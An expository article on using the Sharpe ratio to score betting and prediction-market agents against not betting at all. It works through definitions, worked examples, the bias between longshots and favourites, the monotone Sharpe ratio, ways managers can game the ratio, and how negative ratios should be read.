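# The Sharpe ratio as a score for betting and trading agents, measured against not betting

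## What the Sharpe ratio measures when the alternative is not to bet

The Sharpe ratio measures investment performance relative to risk. It is the average amount by which a strategy's return exceeds a reference return, divided by the standard deviation of that excess, which measures how far single results typically lie from their average. The American economist William Sharpe introduced the ratio in 1966 to compare mutual funds, and others have since applied it to gambling. *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (Uhrín, Šourek and colleagues, 2021), for instance, tests a strategy that picks the horse-racing, basketball and football bets with the highest Sharpe ratio. The usual alternative to a mutual fund is a safe investment such as a Treasury bill, but a bettor can simply keep the money.

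### Contracts, prices and returns

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) uses such markets to test language models' forecasts. In these markets, a Yes contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, while a No contract pays $1 if the event does not happen and nothing otherwise. Each contract is priced between $0 and $1.

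Suppose a Yes contract costs 80 cents and a No contract costs 20. One dollar then buys 1.25 Yes contracts or 5 No contracts. The Yes buyer gets back 1.25 dollars if the event happens, the No buyer gets back 5 dollars if it doesn't, and the loser gets nothing. The amount returned per dollar staked is the gross return. Money that isn't bet has a gross return of 1.

Traders read a price as a probability because it is the probability at which a buyer would break even on average. Let q be the price of the Yes contract and p the true probability of the event. A dollar buys 1/q contracts, each of which pays a dollar with probability p, so the expected gross return is p/q, which equals 1 exactly when p equals q. At a price of 80 cents, a buyer would break even on average if the event had an 80% probability, and would gain on average only if it were more likely. When exchange fees keep the Yes and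 No prices from adding up to exactly 1 dollar, Yang and colleagues rescale them slightly.

Bookmakers quote the payout per dollar bet instead of the price of a one-dollar payout. Odds of 1.9 mean that a winning one-dollar bet returns $1.90, which is equivalent to paying about 53 cents for a payout of one dollar. The bookmaker's cut makes not betting a harder standard to beat than it sounds. Uhrín and colleagues give the example of a fair coin with odds of 1.9 on both heads and tails. The two implied probabilities add up to about 1.05, and the excess over 1 is the source of the bookmaker's profit. Either bet returns 95 cents per dollar on average, so anyone who bets on this coin should expect to do worse than someone who doesn't.

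### Sharpe's two definitions

According to Sharpe's list of publications, *Online Articles and Papers*, the measure comes from his article "Mutual Fund Performance" (*The Journal of Business*, January 1966). Sharpe called it the reward-to-variability ratio. The investment firm Elm Wealth (2017) gives the original formula as the expected return minus the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation. The risk-free rate is what an investor could earn without taking risk, in practice the yield on short-term government debt.

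In 1994 Sharpe restated the measure in more general terms, in an article called "The Sharpe Ratio" in *The Journal of Portfolio Management*. The reference no longer had to be riskless. It could be any benchmark, and the quantity of interest became the difference between the return on the strategy and the return on the benchmark over the same period. Write R for the strategy's return, B for the reference return and D for the difference R − B. The ratio is then

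$$S = \frac{E[D]}{\sigma(D)}$$

where E stands for the expected value and σ for the standard deviation. In the slides of a 1997 talk, Sharpe, in *Mutual Fund Performance Measurement*, keeps the name "excess return" for a difference from a risk-free instrument and uses "differential return" for a difference from a benchmark portfolio. When the reference is cash the two are the same number.

This first form looks forward. It requires the true probabilities of all outcomes, which a bettor never has. According to Kidd (2011), in *The Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio*, Sharpe designed the measure as a forecasting tool of this kind, and practitioners later took to computing it from past returns. The historical form replaces the expected value and the standard deviation with estimates from a record of n results:

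$$\bar{D} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(D_i - \bar{D}\right)^2, \qquad \hat{S} = \frac{\bar{D}}{s}$$

The divisor n − 1 corrects for a small bias. The sum uses deviations from the sample's own average, which is always a little closer to the data than the true average is, so dividing by n would understate the variance. Gregory Gundersen's blog post *The Sharpe Ratio* uses n − 1, while Sharpe's 1997 study of mutual fund ratings, *Morningstar's Performance Measures*, divides by n because its figures summarise past data and do not estimate future values. The choice hardly matters with hundreds of results, but with ten it changes the second decimal place.

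### Why the ratio ignores the size of the stake

The Sharpe ratio accounts for risk by dividing a strategy's mean excess return by its standard deviation, rather than, for example, subtracting a penalty from its average return. It divides because an investor can mix any strategy with cash to change the size of the position. Sharpe shows that multiplying a position by a positive factor k multiplies both the mean excess return and the standard deviation by k, so their ratio stays the same.

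Sharpe's online teaching notes *Portfolios of Two Assets* give the example of a riskless asset that yields 6% and a risky one with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 15%. The risky asset has a ratio of (10 − 6)/15, or 0.27. An investor who borrows an amount equal to half their own capital at 6% and puts everything into the risky asset can expect a return of 12% on that capital, with a standard deviation of 22.5%. The ratio is then (12 − 6)/22.5, which is also 0.27.

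The same holds for bets. Take a bettor who has 1 dollar available for each event, stakes a fraction f of it and keeps the rest. With R as the gross return on the staked part, the return on the whole dollar is

$$fR + (1-f)\cdot 1 = 1 + f(R-1)$$

If a bettor stakes a fraction f of a dollar and keeps the rest in cash, the excess over not betting is f(R − 1), where R is the amount returned per dollar staked. The fraction f multiplies both the mean and the standard deviation of this excess, so it cancels out of the Sharpe ratio. Bettors often mix bets and cash this way. Uhrín and colleagues describe "fractional" strategies, in which the bettor calculates a set of stakes, places only a fixed share of each and keeps the rest in cash.

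The Sharpe ratio can therefore rank two strategies in the opposite order from their average profits. For example, suppose one bettor buys contracts at 50 cents on events with a true probability of 60%, and another buys at 80 cents on events with a true probability of 88%. The first gains an average of 20 cents per dollar staked, with a standard deviation of 98 cents, and the second gains 10 cents, with a standard deviation of 41 cents. Their Sharpe ratios are 0.20 and 0.25. If the first bettor stakes only 41 cents of each dollar and keeps the rest, the risk falls to the second bettor's level, but the average gain falls to about 8 cents, which is less than the second bettor's 10.

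Sharpe makes the same comparison between two funds in *Morningstar's Performance Measures*. An investor wants a standard deviation of 10%. Fund Y has that standard deviation and an expected return of 11%. Fund X is riskier, but a mixture of two thirds X and one third Treasury bills also has a standard deviation of 10%, and its expected return is 12%. Fund X is therefore the better choice even for a cautious investor. Sharpe limits this comparison to an investor who will hold only one risky fund, can lend or borrow freely, and wants to know "which is the single best fund".

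Those conditions hold only partly for a bettor. A bettor can always scale a risky strategy down to match a safe one by keeping money back. Scaling up requires a larger bankroll or a loan, and *Portfolios of Two Assets* notes that investors may have to borrow at a higher rate than they can lend at, in which case the ratio changes with the amount borrowed. The ratio also changes with the size of the bet when a large order pushes up the price of a thinly traded contract. Because the ratio is calculated for one strategy in isolation, it also leaves out whatever else the bettor owns. For example, a contract that pays when a particular party wins an election may be worth more to someone whose business would suffer from that result than to anyone else.

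The argument also makes a stronger assumption, that investors care only about the mean and standard deviation of returns. Sharpe observes that scale-independent measures require few assumptions about preferences beyond the idea that return is good and risk is bad, which is true if one accepts the standard deviation as the measure of risk. Two strategies with the same mean and standard deviation get the same score, even if one makes small steady gains with a rare large loss and the other makes small steady losses with a rare large gain. Kidd traces the assumption to Harry Markowitz's portfolio theory and concludes that the ratio suits strategies with normally distributed returns (a bell curve) but not asymmetric ones. A dollar bet on a single contract has two possible results, one of which is zero. The ratio is tolerable when the contract's price is near 50 cents, because the two results are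 then about equally far from the average, but it is less suitable at other prices, where the distances differ.

### A gross return of 1 as the reference

For a bettor whose alternative is to do nothing, the reference return B is 1 on every event. Yang and colleagues also use 1 as the break-even point when they report the average returns that language models would have earned. A reference of 1 assumes that idle money earns nothing. This makes little difference for a bet on tonight's basketball game, but it matters more for a contract that ties up the stake for a year, when a savings account would have paid interest. Uhrín and colleagues include cash in their general model as an extra asset that pays 1 in every outcome, and note that this figure could be adjusted for interest or inflation.

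The same researchers drop the risk-free rate from the Sharpe ratio because sports betting has no risk-free investment. This doesn't change the measure, because their formula uses net odds (gross odds minus 1), which already subtract the stake that a bettor would keep by not betting.

Subtracting a constant reference, here 1, from every return lowers the mean by 1 but leaves the standard deviation unchanged, because every return stays the same distance from the mean.

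Suppose a bettor makes ten bets of 1 dollar each at a price of 50 cents and wins six. Each winning bet brings back 2 dollars, and each losing bet brings back nothing.

| | Gross return | Excess over not betting |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 6 winning bets | 2 | +1 |
| Each of 4 losing bets | 0 | −1 |
| Mean | 1.20 | +0.20 |
| Sample standard deviation | 1.033 | 1.033 |
| Mean divided by standard deviation | 1.16 | 0.19 |

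The six wins lie 0.8 above the mean and the four losses 1.2 below it, so the squared deviations add up to 6 × 0.64 + 4 × 1.44 = 9.6. Dividing by 9 gives a variance of 1.067, and so a standard deviation of 1.033. The Sharpe ratio is 0.20/1.033, or 0.19. Dividing by 10 instead would have given a ratio of 0.20, which is also the forward-looking ratio of a bettor whose true probability of winning such bets is exactly 60%.

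The 1.16 in the table comes from forgetting to subtract the reference, and it is meaningless. By that method, a bettor who won only three of the ten bets, losing 40% of the money staked, would still have a positive figure of 0.62, since gross returns are never below zero. The method also gives higher figures for smaller stakes. If the bettor with six wins stakes 50 cents of each dollar and keeps the rest, the figure rises from 1.16 to 2.13, and with stakes of one cent it reaches 97. The bets are the same in each case, and the proper ratio stays at 0.19.

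### The score of a bettor who never bets

An agent that never bets has an excess return of 0 on every event, so the mean and standard deviation of its excess returns are both 0. Its Sharpe ratio is 0/0, which is undefined.

Sources disagree about the Sharpe ratio of not betting. Kidd gives a portfolio of risk-free assets a ratio of zero. Uhrín and colleagues remark in a footnote that a strategy with no wagers would have zero variance and hence an infinite ratio. This contradicts their own formula, in which the net odds on cash are zero, so the numerator and denominator are both zero and the ratio is undefined. The ratio would be infinite only if it were calculated from gross returns, which would make it 1/0.

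Shrinking the stakes toward zero doesn't determine a score for not betting either. The bettor with six wins keeps a ratio of 0.19 at any stake size above zero, and the bettor with three wins keeps a ratio of −0.41. The limit therefore depends on which strategy is scaled down, and there is no reason to choose one strategy's ratio over another's as the score for not betting.

Scoring an agent that never bets as 0 is therefore a convention. It is a sensible one, because a bettor who breaks even also scores 0, and a positive score then means that the bettor made more than the money would have made sitting idle. This gives the sign of the ratio a clear meaning, but whether the size of a negative score also has one is disputed.

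A more practical difficulty is that the ratio depends on whether the record includes events the bettor passed on. Suppose the bettor with six wins out of ten also passed on ten other events. If the record covers only the bets, the ratio is 0.19. If it covers all twenty events, with an excess of 0 for each one passed on, the mean falls to 0.10, the standard deviation falls to 0.72, and the ratio is 0.14. The cash-mixing argument does not apply here because it requires every stake to change by the same factor, and this bettor staked a dollar on some events and nothing on others. Anyone comparing a selective bettor with one who bets on everything has to decide which record to use, and that decision can change which bettor ranks higher.

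### Per event and per year

The Sharpe ratio of 0.19 is per bet, so it isn't directly comparable to the larger annual figures that readers may know from finance. In Sharpe's study of 1,286 mutual funds, most of the annual ratios lie between 0 and 2.

Sharpe multiplies a monthly ratio by √12, about 3.5, to get the annual one. Over twelve months the mean excess return is twelve times the monthly mean, ignoring compounding. The standard deviation is only √12 times as large if the months are independent, because good and bad months partly cancel. For daily returns, Gundersen multiplies by √252, where 252 is the number of trading days in a year, and warns that the rule fails when returns are correlated.

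For a bettor, the annualizing factor depends on how many bets settle in a year. With the same skill and prices, a ratio of 0.19 per event becomes 1.9 per year with 100 independent bets of equal size, but only 0.6 with ten. Independence is also a strong assumption for bets. Yang and colleagues group their contracts under broader questions, such as which team will win a basketball championship. Since only one team can win, the results of contracts on different teams are correlated. An annual ratio that treats such bets as independent could be much too high or much too low. The per-event ratio avoids this problem because it isn't annualized, but it treats a bet that settles in an hour the same as one that settles in six months.

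### Cash or an index as the reference

Professional investors often want to know whether a manager beat the market, so they subtract the return on a market index instead of the risk-free rate used in Sharpe's first formula. The result is usually called the information ratio. Sharpe's 1994 definition includes it as a special case, and *Morningstar's Risk-Adjusted Ratings* calls it the "selection Sharpe ratio". Gundersen attributes the frequent confusion between the Sharpe and information ratios to these overlapping definitions.

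The difference is not only in name, because a reference that varies from one event to the next, as an index does, changes the standard deviation of the excess as well as its mean. Suppose that a mechanical bettor buys the Yes contract at 50 cents on each of the same ten events and wins five times, which is break-even. Suppose also that the bettor with six wins held the same contract on nine of the events and won with the No contract on the tenth. Measured against the mechanical bettor, the excess is 0 nine times and +2 once. The mean is 0.20, the same as against cash, but the standard deviation is only 0.63, so the ratio is 0.32 instead of 0.19.

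Kidd reports that even the choice between two similar stock indices can noticeably shift a manager's information ratio. For bettors, the choice between an index and cash can change the ratio's sign. If the mechanical bettor had won two of ten bets and the other bettor three, again with a single disagreement, the other bettor's ratio against the mechanical bettor would still be 0.32. Against not betting, it would be −0.41, because the other bettor would have lost 4 dollars overall.

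## How the ratio treats longshots, favourites and rare large wins

A bet on a yes-or-no event has only two possible results, so its Sharpe ratio follows from two numbers: the true probability p of the event and the price q of the Yes contract. A one-dollar bet gains 1/q − 1 if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't, so the mean excess return is

$$E[D] = p\left(\frac{1}{q}-1\right) - (1-p) = \frac{p-q}{q}$$

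The two results lie 1/q apart. A quantity that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), and stretching the distance between its two values from 1 to 1/q stretches the standard deviation by the same factor:

$$\sigma(D) = \frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{q}$$

Dividing one by the other removes the q underneath both:

$$S_{\text{Yes}} = \frac{p-q}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

A No contract costs 1 − q and pays with probability 1 − p. Putting these into the same formula gives the mirror image:

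$$S_{\text{No}} = \frac{q-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

At any given price, then, the two sides of a market have ratios of equal size and opposite sign, if fees are left out.

The ratio's numerator is the bettor's edge in dollars per contract. The denominator is the standard deviation of what one contract pays, which depends only on the event's probability. It is 0.50 at a probability of 50% and 0.17 at 3% or 97%, so a one-cent edge adds about three times as much to the ratio at 3% or 97% as it does at 50%.

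A winning one-dollar bet gains 1/q − 1 and a losing one loses 1, so the two outcomes differ by the full odds, 1/q. Uhrín and colleagues print a variance formula that mistakenly uses the net odds, 1/q − 1, instead. The error matters most for favourites, which are contracts priced near 1 dollar. At a price of 95 cents, it makes the standard deviation 20 times too small and the ratio 20 times too large.

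### Three good bets

Here are three bets that each have a positive expected gain. The last is a longshot, a contract with a price near zero.

| Bet | True probability | Price | Expected gain per dollar | Standard deviation per dollar | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 0.97 | $0.95 | 2.1% | $0.18 | 0.117 |
| Near-even bet | 0.55 | $0.50 | 10% | $0.99 | 0.101 |
| Longshot | 0.02 | $0.01 | 100% | $14.00 | 0.071 |

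The ratio ranks the three bets in the opposite order from their expected gain per dollar staked. The longshot doubles the bettor's money on average, while the favourite adds 2 cents to the dollar. The case for the ratio's order is that bettors can keep part of their money in cash. If each bettor has a dollar per event and accepts a standard deviation of 18 cents, the buyer of favourites can stake the whole dollar and gains 2.1 cents on average, the bettor on near-even events can stake 18 cents and gains 1.8, and the buyer of longshots can stake 1.3 cents and gains 1.3. If the standard deviation captures everything the bettors dislike about risk, the favourite is the best bet of the three.

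It comes close to doing so when the bets are numerous and independent, because the total of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve even if the single results do not. After a thousand separate one-dollar bets, the chance of being behind is about 0.02% for the buyer of favourites, 0.07% for the bettor on near-even events and 0.5% for the buyer of longshots. The Sharpe ratio ranks the three in the same order, with the buyer of favourites highest. A bettor who makes many such bets, can choose any stake and mainly wants to avoid ending behind has good reason to follow the ratio.

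This comparison depends on being free to choose any stake. The average profits after those thousand bets are $21, $100 and $1,000. To match the longshot's average gain of a dollar per event, the buyer of favourites has to stake $47.50 each time. As Uhrín and colleagues point out, bookmakers often cap the size of a bet. Under a cap of one dollar per event, the longshots earn nearly 50 times as much as the favourites, so the ratio is a poor guide to which to buy.

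Even without a cap, the comparison depends on how much the bettor can afford to lose. With $47.50 staked on each favourite, the standard deviation is $8.53, still well below the longshot's $14. But the buyer of favourites loses $47.50 on three events in every hundred, while the buyer of longshots never loses more than $1 on an event. For someone with only $50 and a handful of events to bet on, the longshots are safer.

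These calculations also assume that p is known, and the ratio is sensitive to small errors in it. If the favourite's true probability is 96% and not 97%, its ratio drops from 0.117 to 0.051. The same one-point error lowers the near-even bet's ratio only from 0.101 to 0.080, but it eliminates the longshot's edge. Uhrín and colleagues warn that choosing stakes to maximise the Sharpe ratio suffers from this sensitivity and often leads to extreme positions. In one of their examples, a coin lands tails 40% of the time, a bookmaker who thinks the figure is 35% offers odds of 2.71 on tails, and a bettor thinks it is 45%. The bettor is right to bet on tails, but expects to gain 22% per dollar when the true expected gain is 8.4%. By the formula above, the bettor would calculate a ratio of about 0.16, when the actual ratio is about 0.06.

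### Why a large win counts as risk

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so a result above the mean counts as much as one equally far below it. The longshot in the table has a mean gain of $1. A win, at +$99, lies 98 above that mean and contributes 0.02 × 98², or about 192, to the variance. The losses, at −$1, lie 2 below it and contribute 0.98 × 2², or about 4. So 98% of the longshot's variance comes from the possibility of winning, while 97% of the favourite's comes from the possibility of losing. In general, the winning result accounts for a share 1 − p of the variance, where p is the probability of winning. The ratio divides by the standard deviation in both cases, although the longshot's $14 mostly reflects the size of its possible win and the favourite's 18 cents the size of its possible loss. Uhrín and colleagues report that critics often object to variance on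 this ground, and call the penalty on unusually high returns "obviously undesirable".

Two bets can have the same Sharpe ratio but very different patterns of wins and losses. Suppose one bettor pays 95 cents for a contract that pays $1 if an event with a probability of 97% happens. This bettor usually gains 5 cents and occasionally loses 95. Another bettor pays 1 cent for a contract that pays $1 if an event with a probability of 3% happens, and usually loses 1 cent but occasionally gains 99. Both gain 2 cents per contract on average, with a standard deviation of 17 cents, so both have a ratio of 0.117.

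Skewness distinguishes the two bets. It is the average cubed difference from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. Cubing keeps the sign, so skewness is negative when the rare results are large losses and positive when they are large gains. It is −5.5 for the first bet and +5.5 for the second, but the Sharpe ratio does not measure it.

There is also a ceiling on the ratio of a longshot, however cheap it is. Setting the price to zero in the formula gives

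$$S_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

The ratio's ceiling is 0.143 for an event with a 2% probability and 5.7 for one with a 97% probability. A free contract on a 1% event has a ratio of 0.101, the same as the near-even bet in the table and lower than the favourite, even though its holder cannot lose money.

An arbitrage is an opportunity to gain with no possibility of loss. In *Gain, Loss, and Asset Pricing*, Bernardo and Ledoit (2000) base an argument about pricing on the Sharpe ratio's failure to identify such opportunities. A common way to bound an asset's price is to assume that a working market offers no investment that is too good to be true. If "too good" means a Sharpe ratio above some limit, this assumption does not rule out free lottery tickets. Bernardo and Ledoit instead use the ratio of expected gains to expected losses, which is infinite for a free ticket, however small its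 chance of winning.

### One large win among a hundred bets

The same thing happens in records of past results. Suppose a bettor stakes $1 on each of 100 events. On 99 of them the price is 50 cents, and the bettor wins 60 and loses 39. On the last, the bettor buys contracts at 2 cents each and wins, gaining $49. Now suppose the last win had brought in only $1, like the others.

| | With the win of +49 | With that win cut to +1 |
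|---|---|---|
| Total profit | $70 | $22 |
| Mean excess return | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Sample standard deviation | 4.98 | 0.98 |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.141 | 0.224 |

The bettor has lost more than two thirds of the profit and gained more than half again on the ratio. (Dividing by 100 instead of 99 when calculating the variance gives 0.141 and 0.226. The remaining figures for this record use that divisor, because it keeps the algebra short.)

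It is possible to say exactly how large a win has to be before it starts to hurt. Increasing a single result slightly increases the mean, and if the result is above the mean it increases the standard deviation as well. The ratio goes up only as long as the result is smaller than the average squared result divided by the average result. With a large win of y in this record, the squares add up to 99 + y² and the results to 21 + y, so the condition is

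$$y < \frac{99 + y^2}{21 + y}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad y < \frac{99}{21} \approx 4.71$$

The ratio rises with the size of the win, peaking at 0.240 when the win is $4.71. It then falls to 0.141 at $49 and approaches about 0.10 as the win grows without limit, so the bettor would have a lower ratio if the contract had paid $1 million than if it had paid $2.

The effect also doesn't require a record with many losses. The appendix to *Safety Third* (2015) starts with a strategy that returns 0.1% on average with a standard deviation of 1%, a ratio of 0.1, and adds a one-in-10,000 chance of a 25% bonus. The investor is never worse off and occasionally much better off, but the ratio falls to about 0.099. Only a large bonus has this effect, and with these figures a rare bonus of less than about 20% would raise the ratio.

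### The monotone Sharpe ratio

*Monotone Sharpe ratios and related measures of investment performance* (Zhitlukhin, 2018) starts from the observation that the Sharpe ratio is not monotone, meaning that one strategy can always return more than another and still have the lower ratio. In the paper's example, a bell-shaped return has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so its ratio is 1. If the investor gives up any return above 1, the mean falls to 0.60 and the standard deviation to 0.58, which raises the ratio to 1.03.

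Zhitlukhin's repair turns the defect into the definition. If throwing money away can raise the ratio, let the score be the highest ratio that any amount of throwing away can achieve:

$$\mathbb{S}_p(X) = \sup_{Y \le X} \frac{E Y}{\sigma_p(Y)}$$

Here X is the excess return, Y is any return that never exceeds X, and "sup" means the highest value that such returns can reach or approach. The p sets how the formula measures spread and is not a probability. When p = 2, the measure σ₂ is the ordinary standard deviation.

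Searching through every possible way of discarding money sounds hopeless, but Zhitlukhin proves that for p = 2 the problem comes down to finding one number, c:

$$\frac{1}{1+(\mathbb{S}_2(X))^2} = \min_{c} E\left[(1-cX)_+^2\right]$$

The subscript plus means that negative values count as zero. The formula holds for any return with a positive mean and some chance of a loss.

Without the plus, the expectation is 1 − 2cE[X] + c²E[X²], which is smallest when c = E[X]/E[X²]. Its minimum is the variance of X divided by E[X²], which equals 1/(1 + S²), where S is the ordinary Sharpe ratio, so the formula is a roundabout way of calculating S. With the plus, every result above 1/c contributes zero, just as a result of exactly 1/c would. This makes 1/c a cap on wins, and the minimisation finds the best cap.

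For the record with the large win, the best c is 21/99, which puts the cap at $4.71, the turning point found above. The average of the squared terms is then 0.9455, and the monotone Sharpe ratio is 0.240. The record in which the last win brought only $1 keeps its ordinary ratio of 0.226, so the more profitable record now ranks higher, as it should. Under the monotone ratio, a large win no longer lowers the score, but the part above the cap doesn't raise it either, so the score is 0.240 whether the win is $5, $49 or a million dollars.

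*Semimartingale theory of monotone mean–variance portfolio allocation* (2019) equates the monotone Sharpe ratio with the "arbitrage-adjusted Sharpe ratio" that Černý proposed in 2003, at least for investments with a positive mean and some risk of loss. *The Hansen ratio in mean–variance portfolio theory* (2020) describes the same kind of adjustment as setting aside some cash whenever that improves the ratio of what remains. *Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences* (2025) constructs a market in which the best ordinary ratio available by trading is finite but the best monotone ratio is infinite.

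For a single bet with a positive mean on a yes-or-no event, though, the monotone ratio equals the ordinary one. Throwing away part of the win has the same effect as paying a higher price for the contract, which reduces p − q and lowers the ratio, so the best policy is to throw away nothing. All three bets in the earlier table therefore keep their scores.

The free contract on a 1% event also stays at 0.101. Zhitlukhin writes that a return that is never negative and sometimes positive has an infinite monotone ratio, but his argument works only if the return is always positive. The free contract usually pays nothing, and discarding any part of its rare prize does not raise the ratio. The monotone ratio therefore helps a bettor whose record mixes ordinary bets with an occasional jackpot, but it still generally favours favourites over longshots.

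The monotone ratio also doesn't distinguish between bettors who lose on average. With p = 2, it is zero for every return with a mean of zero or less. An agent that never bets gets the same score, because Zhitlukhin defines the ratio as zero for a return that is always zero.

### Frequent small gains and a total loss

Buyers of favourites face the opposite pattern, many small gains and a rare disaster. Vovk (2018), in *Losing money with a high Sharpe ratio*, gives an extreme example. An investor gains 5% in every period except the last, and in the last loses everything. As the number of periods grows, the mean return approaches 5% and the standard deviation approaches zero, because the single disaster carries less and less weight in the average. The ratio is about 0.38 with 100 periods, 1.5 with 1,000 and 4.8 with 10,000. With enough periods it can be made as high as desired, although the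 investor always ends with nothing. Vovk notes that the long-run ratio is just as high if each period carries the same small chance of total loss, in which case the investor is wiped out repeatedly.

In a prediction market, a 5% gain is what a winning contract bought at about 95 cents brings in. Vovk's investor is thus a bettor on favourites who wins 99 times out of 100, or 999 times out of 1,000. Whether such a bettor has lost money depends on how the stakes were set, and the Sharpe ratio contains no information about that. Take the version with 99 wins and one loss:

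- A bettor who stakes a fresh dollar on each event wins $4.95, loses $1 and ends $3.95 ahead.
- A bettor who puts all current wealth into every bet ends with nothing, whichever event brings the loss.
- A bettor who always stakes half of current wealth gains 2.5% on each win, loses half once, and ends with 5.8 times the starting sum.

All three have a ratio of 0.38, because the size of the stake doesn't affect it.

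Uhrín and colleagues call the first arrangement additive and the other two multiplicative. They compare the additive case to a bettor who regularly receives a fixed sum, such as a salary, and bets it each time. In their tests the bettor always reinvests, which they consider more realistic. Vovk's paradox, in which a bettor has a positive ratio but loses money, can arise only with compounding. When each event gets a fresh dollar, the mean excess return is the total profit divided by the number of events, so a bettor with a positive ratio has made money.

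Vovk also works out how high the Sharpe ratio of a money-losing record can be if no single period's loss is too large. A record is money-losing here if an initial investment, reinvested throughout, ends up smaller than it began.

| Largest possible loss in one period | Highest ratio of a record that loses money |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.83 |
| 99% | 1.24 |
| 99.9999% | 2.29 |
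| 100% | no limit |

An investor who never loses more than half in a single period can reach the limit of 0.42 only with a strange record, losing half in about 76% of periods and gaining 840% in the rest. If gains are also capped at 50%, the limit drops to 0.27. Vovk reads the results as a sanity check that the ratio passes, because a high ratio can accompany a loss only if the investor lost nearly everything in one period.

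Vovk's limits are more reassuring for a fund than for someone who buys event contracts, because a diversified fund rarely loses half its value in a month, while a losing contract always takes the whole stake. A bettor's only protection is to stake just part of their money. Anyone who never stakes more than half of their current wealth and has a ratio above 0.42 must have come out ahead. But ratios for single events are usually much lower. The three bets in the earlier table have ratios between 0.07 and 0.12, below even the limit for stakes of 10%, so we can't tell from Vovk's limits whether a bettor who reinvests in bets like these will grow richer or poorer.

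### Raising the ratio on purpose

A fund manager or bettor scored by the Sharpe ratio can exploit this. In *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, Goetzmann, Ingersoll, Spiegel and Welch (2007) found that managers can raise their ratio without forecasting any better, by giving up the chance of large gains and accepting rare large losses.

Giving up large gains raises the ratio because they add more to the standard deviation than to the mean. Suppose the bettor with the $49 win faces the same odds on every event: a 60% chance of gaining $1, a 39% chance of losing $1 and a 1% chance of gaining $49. The bettor sells any winnings above the first dollar to a buyer for a fixed fee per event. The fair fee is 48 cents, which is 1% of $48. At that fee the average gain is still 70 cents per event, but the ratio rises from 0.141 to 0.72.

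So far the bettor has only exchanged an uncertain prize for a steady income of the same average value, which many people would gladly do. But the ratio also rises when the terms are terrible. If the buyer pays only 10 cents, the bettor's average gain falls from 70 cents to 32, yet the ratio is still 0.33, more than twice its original value. Transaction costs therefore offer little protection against gaming. Goetzmann and colleagues likewise found that gaming can substantially affect popular measures even when trading is expensive.

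The other half of the method is to accept rare large losses. Maillard (2017), in *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk*, explains that people who manipulate performance measures generally take on risks that the variance does not reflect. A standard way is to sell out-of-the-money put options, which pay the buyer only if a share price or an index falls far below its current level. The seller keeps a small premium most of the time but pays out heavily in a crash. This raises the average return without raising the variance by much.

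Selling a longshot contract is the equivalent in a prediction market. Suppose buyers will pay 3 cents for a contract that pays $1 if a disaster with a probability of 1% happens. Alongside each one-dollar bet, a bettor who makes the near-even bet in the table, with its ratio of 0.101, sells five of these contracts, all on one disaster unrelated to the bet. The average gain doubles from 10 cents to 20. The standard deviation rises only from $0.99 to $1.11, because a loss that comes once in a hundred events adds little to the average of the squares. The ratio rises to 0.18, and the worst possible loss on one event rises from $1 to $5.85.

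Some of that improvement may be deserved. If the buyers were wrong about the probability, the bettor profited from their mistake. If they knew the probability and paid extra because the disaster would hurt them badly, the bettor is acting as an insurer, and the extra income is payment for bearing the risk of a loss that has not happened yet. The ratio is 0.18 in both cases, and a record that stops before the first disaster looks even better.

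Goetzmann and colleagues show that under certain conditions a measure exists that nobody can game in this way. It resembles the average of a power utility function over the history of returns. The function gives each result a value that falls more and more steeply as the investor's remaining wealth shrinks. With enough risk aversion, this value has no lower limit as wealth approaches zero, so no number of 5% gains can make up for losing everything once.

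## Comparing losing bettors with one another and with abstaining

Most of the bettors in the last section gained on average, so a larger standard deviation lowered their Sharpe ratios. For a bettor who loses on average, a larger standard deviation raises the ratio, because dividing a negative average by a larger positive number gives a result closer to zero. So if two bettors have the same average loss, the more volatile one gets the higher Sharpe ratio.

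Suppose three bettors each lose 4 cents per dollar on average because they overpay for contracts. The Sharpe ratio is −0.134 for the bettor who buys at 95 cents, −0.040 for the one who buys at 50 cents and −0.004 for the one who buys at 1 cent. Among losing bettors, the ratio therefore favours buyers of longshots, the opposite of its tendency to favour buyers of favourites among winning bettors.

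The Sharpe ratio can rank a bettor who loses more per dollar staked above one who loses less. For example, suppose bettor A pays 50 cents for contracts worth 48 cents, and bettor B pays 1 cent for contracts worth 0.8 cents.

| | Bettor A | Bettor B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $0.50 | $0.01 |
| True probability | 48% | 0.8% |
| Average loss per dollar | 4 cents | 20 cents |
| Standard deviation per dollar | $1.00 | $8.91 |
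| Sharpe ratio | −0.040 | −0.022 |

B loses five times as much as A on average but has a higher Sharpe ratio, because its standard deviation is nearly nine times as large. If A keeps the original bet and also puts a dollar on one of B's contracts each time, A's average loss rises from 4 cents to 24, but its ratio improves from −0.040 to −0.027.

The Spaulding Group's *Negative Sharpe ratios* (2009), a blog post from a performance-measurement firm, explains that fund managers long paid little attention to negative ratios because long-run excess returns were usually positive in a rising market. After the losses of 2008, many funds had negative ratios.

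### Sharpe's defence of negative ratios

Sharpe thinks the ranking is right. David Spaulding wrote about the problem on The Spaulding Group's blog, and the firm published Sharpe's reply. In it, Sharpe extends the cash-mixing argument to losing funds. When the mixtures have equal risk, the one containing the fund with the higher ratio has the "better (or less bad)" performance. Spaulding had considered negative ratios a problem but came to believe they are correct.

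The argument works for A and B. If B stakes only 11 cents of each dollar and keeps the rest, its standard deviation falls to A's $1.00 and its average loss falls to 2.2 cents, compared with A's 4. B also loses less if A is scaled up to match B's standard deviation. A would have to stake $8.92 per event and would lose 36 cents on average, compared with B's 20.

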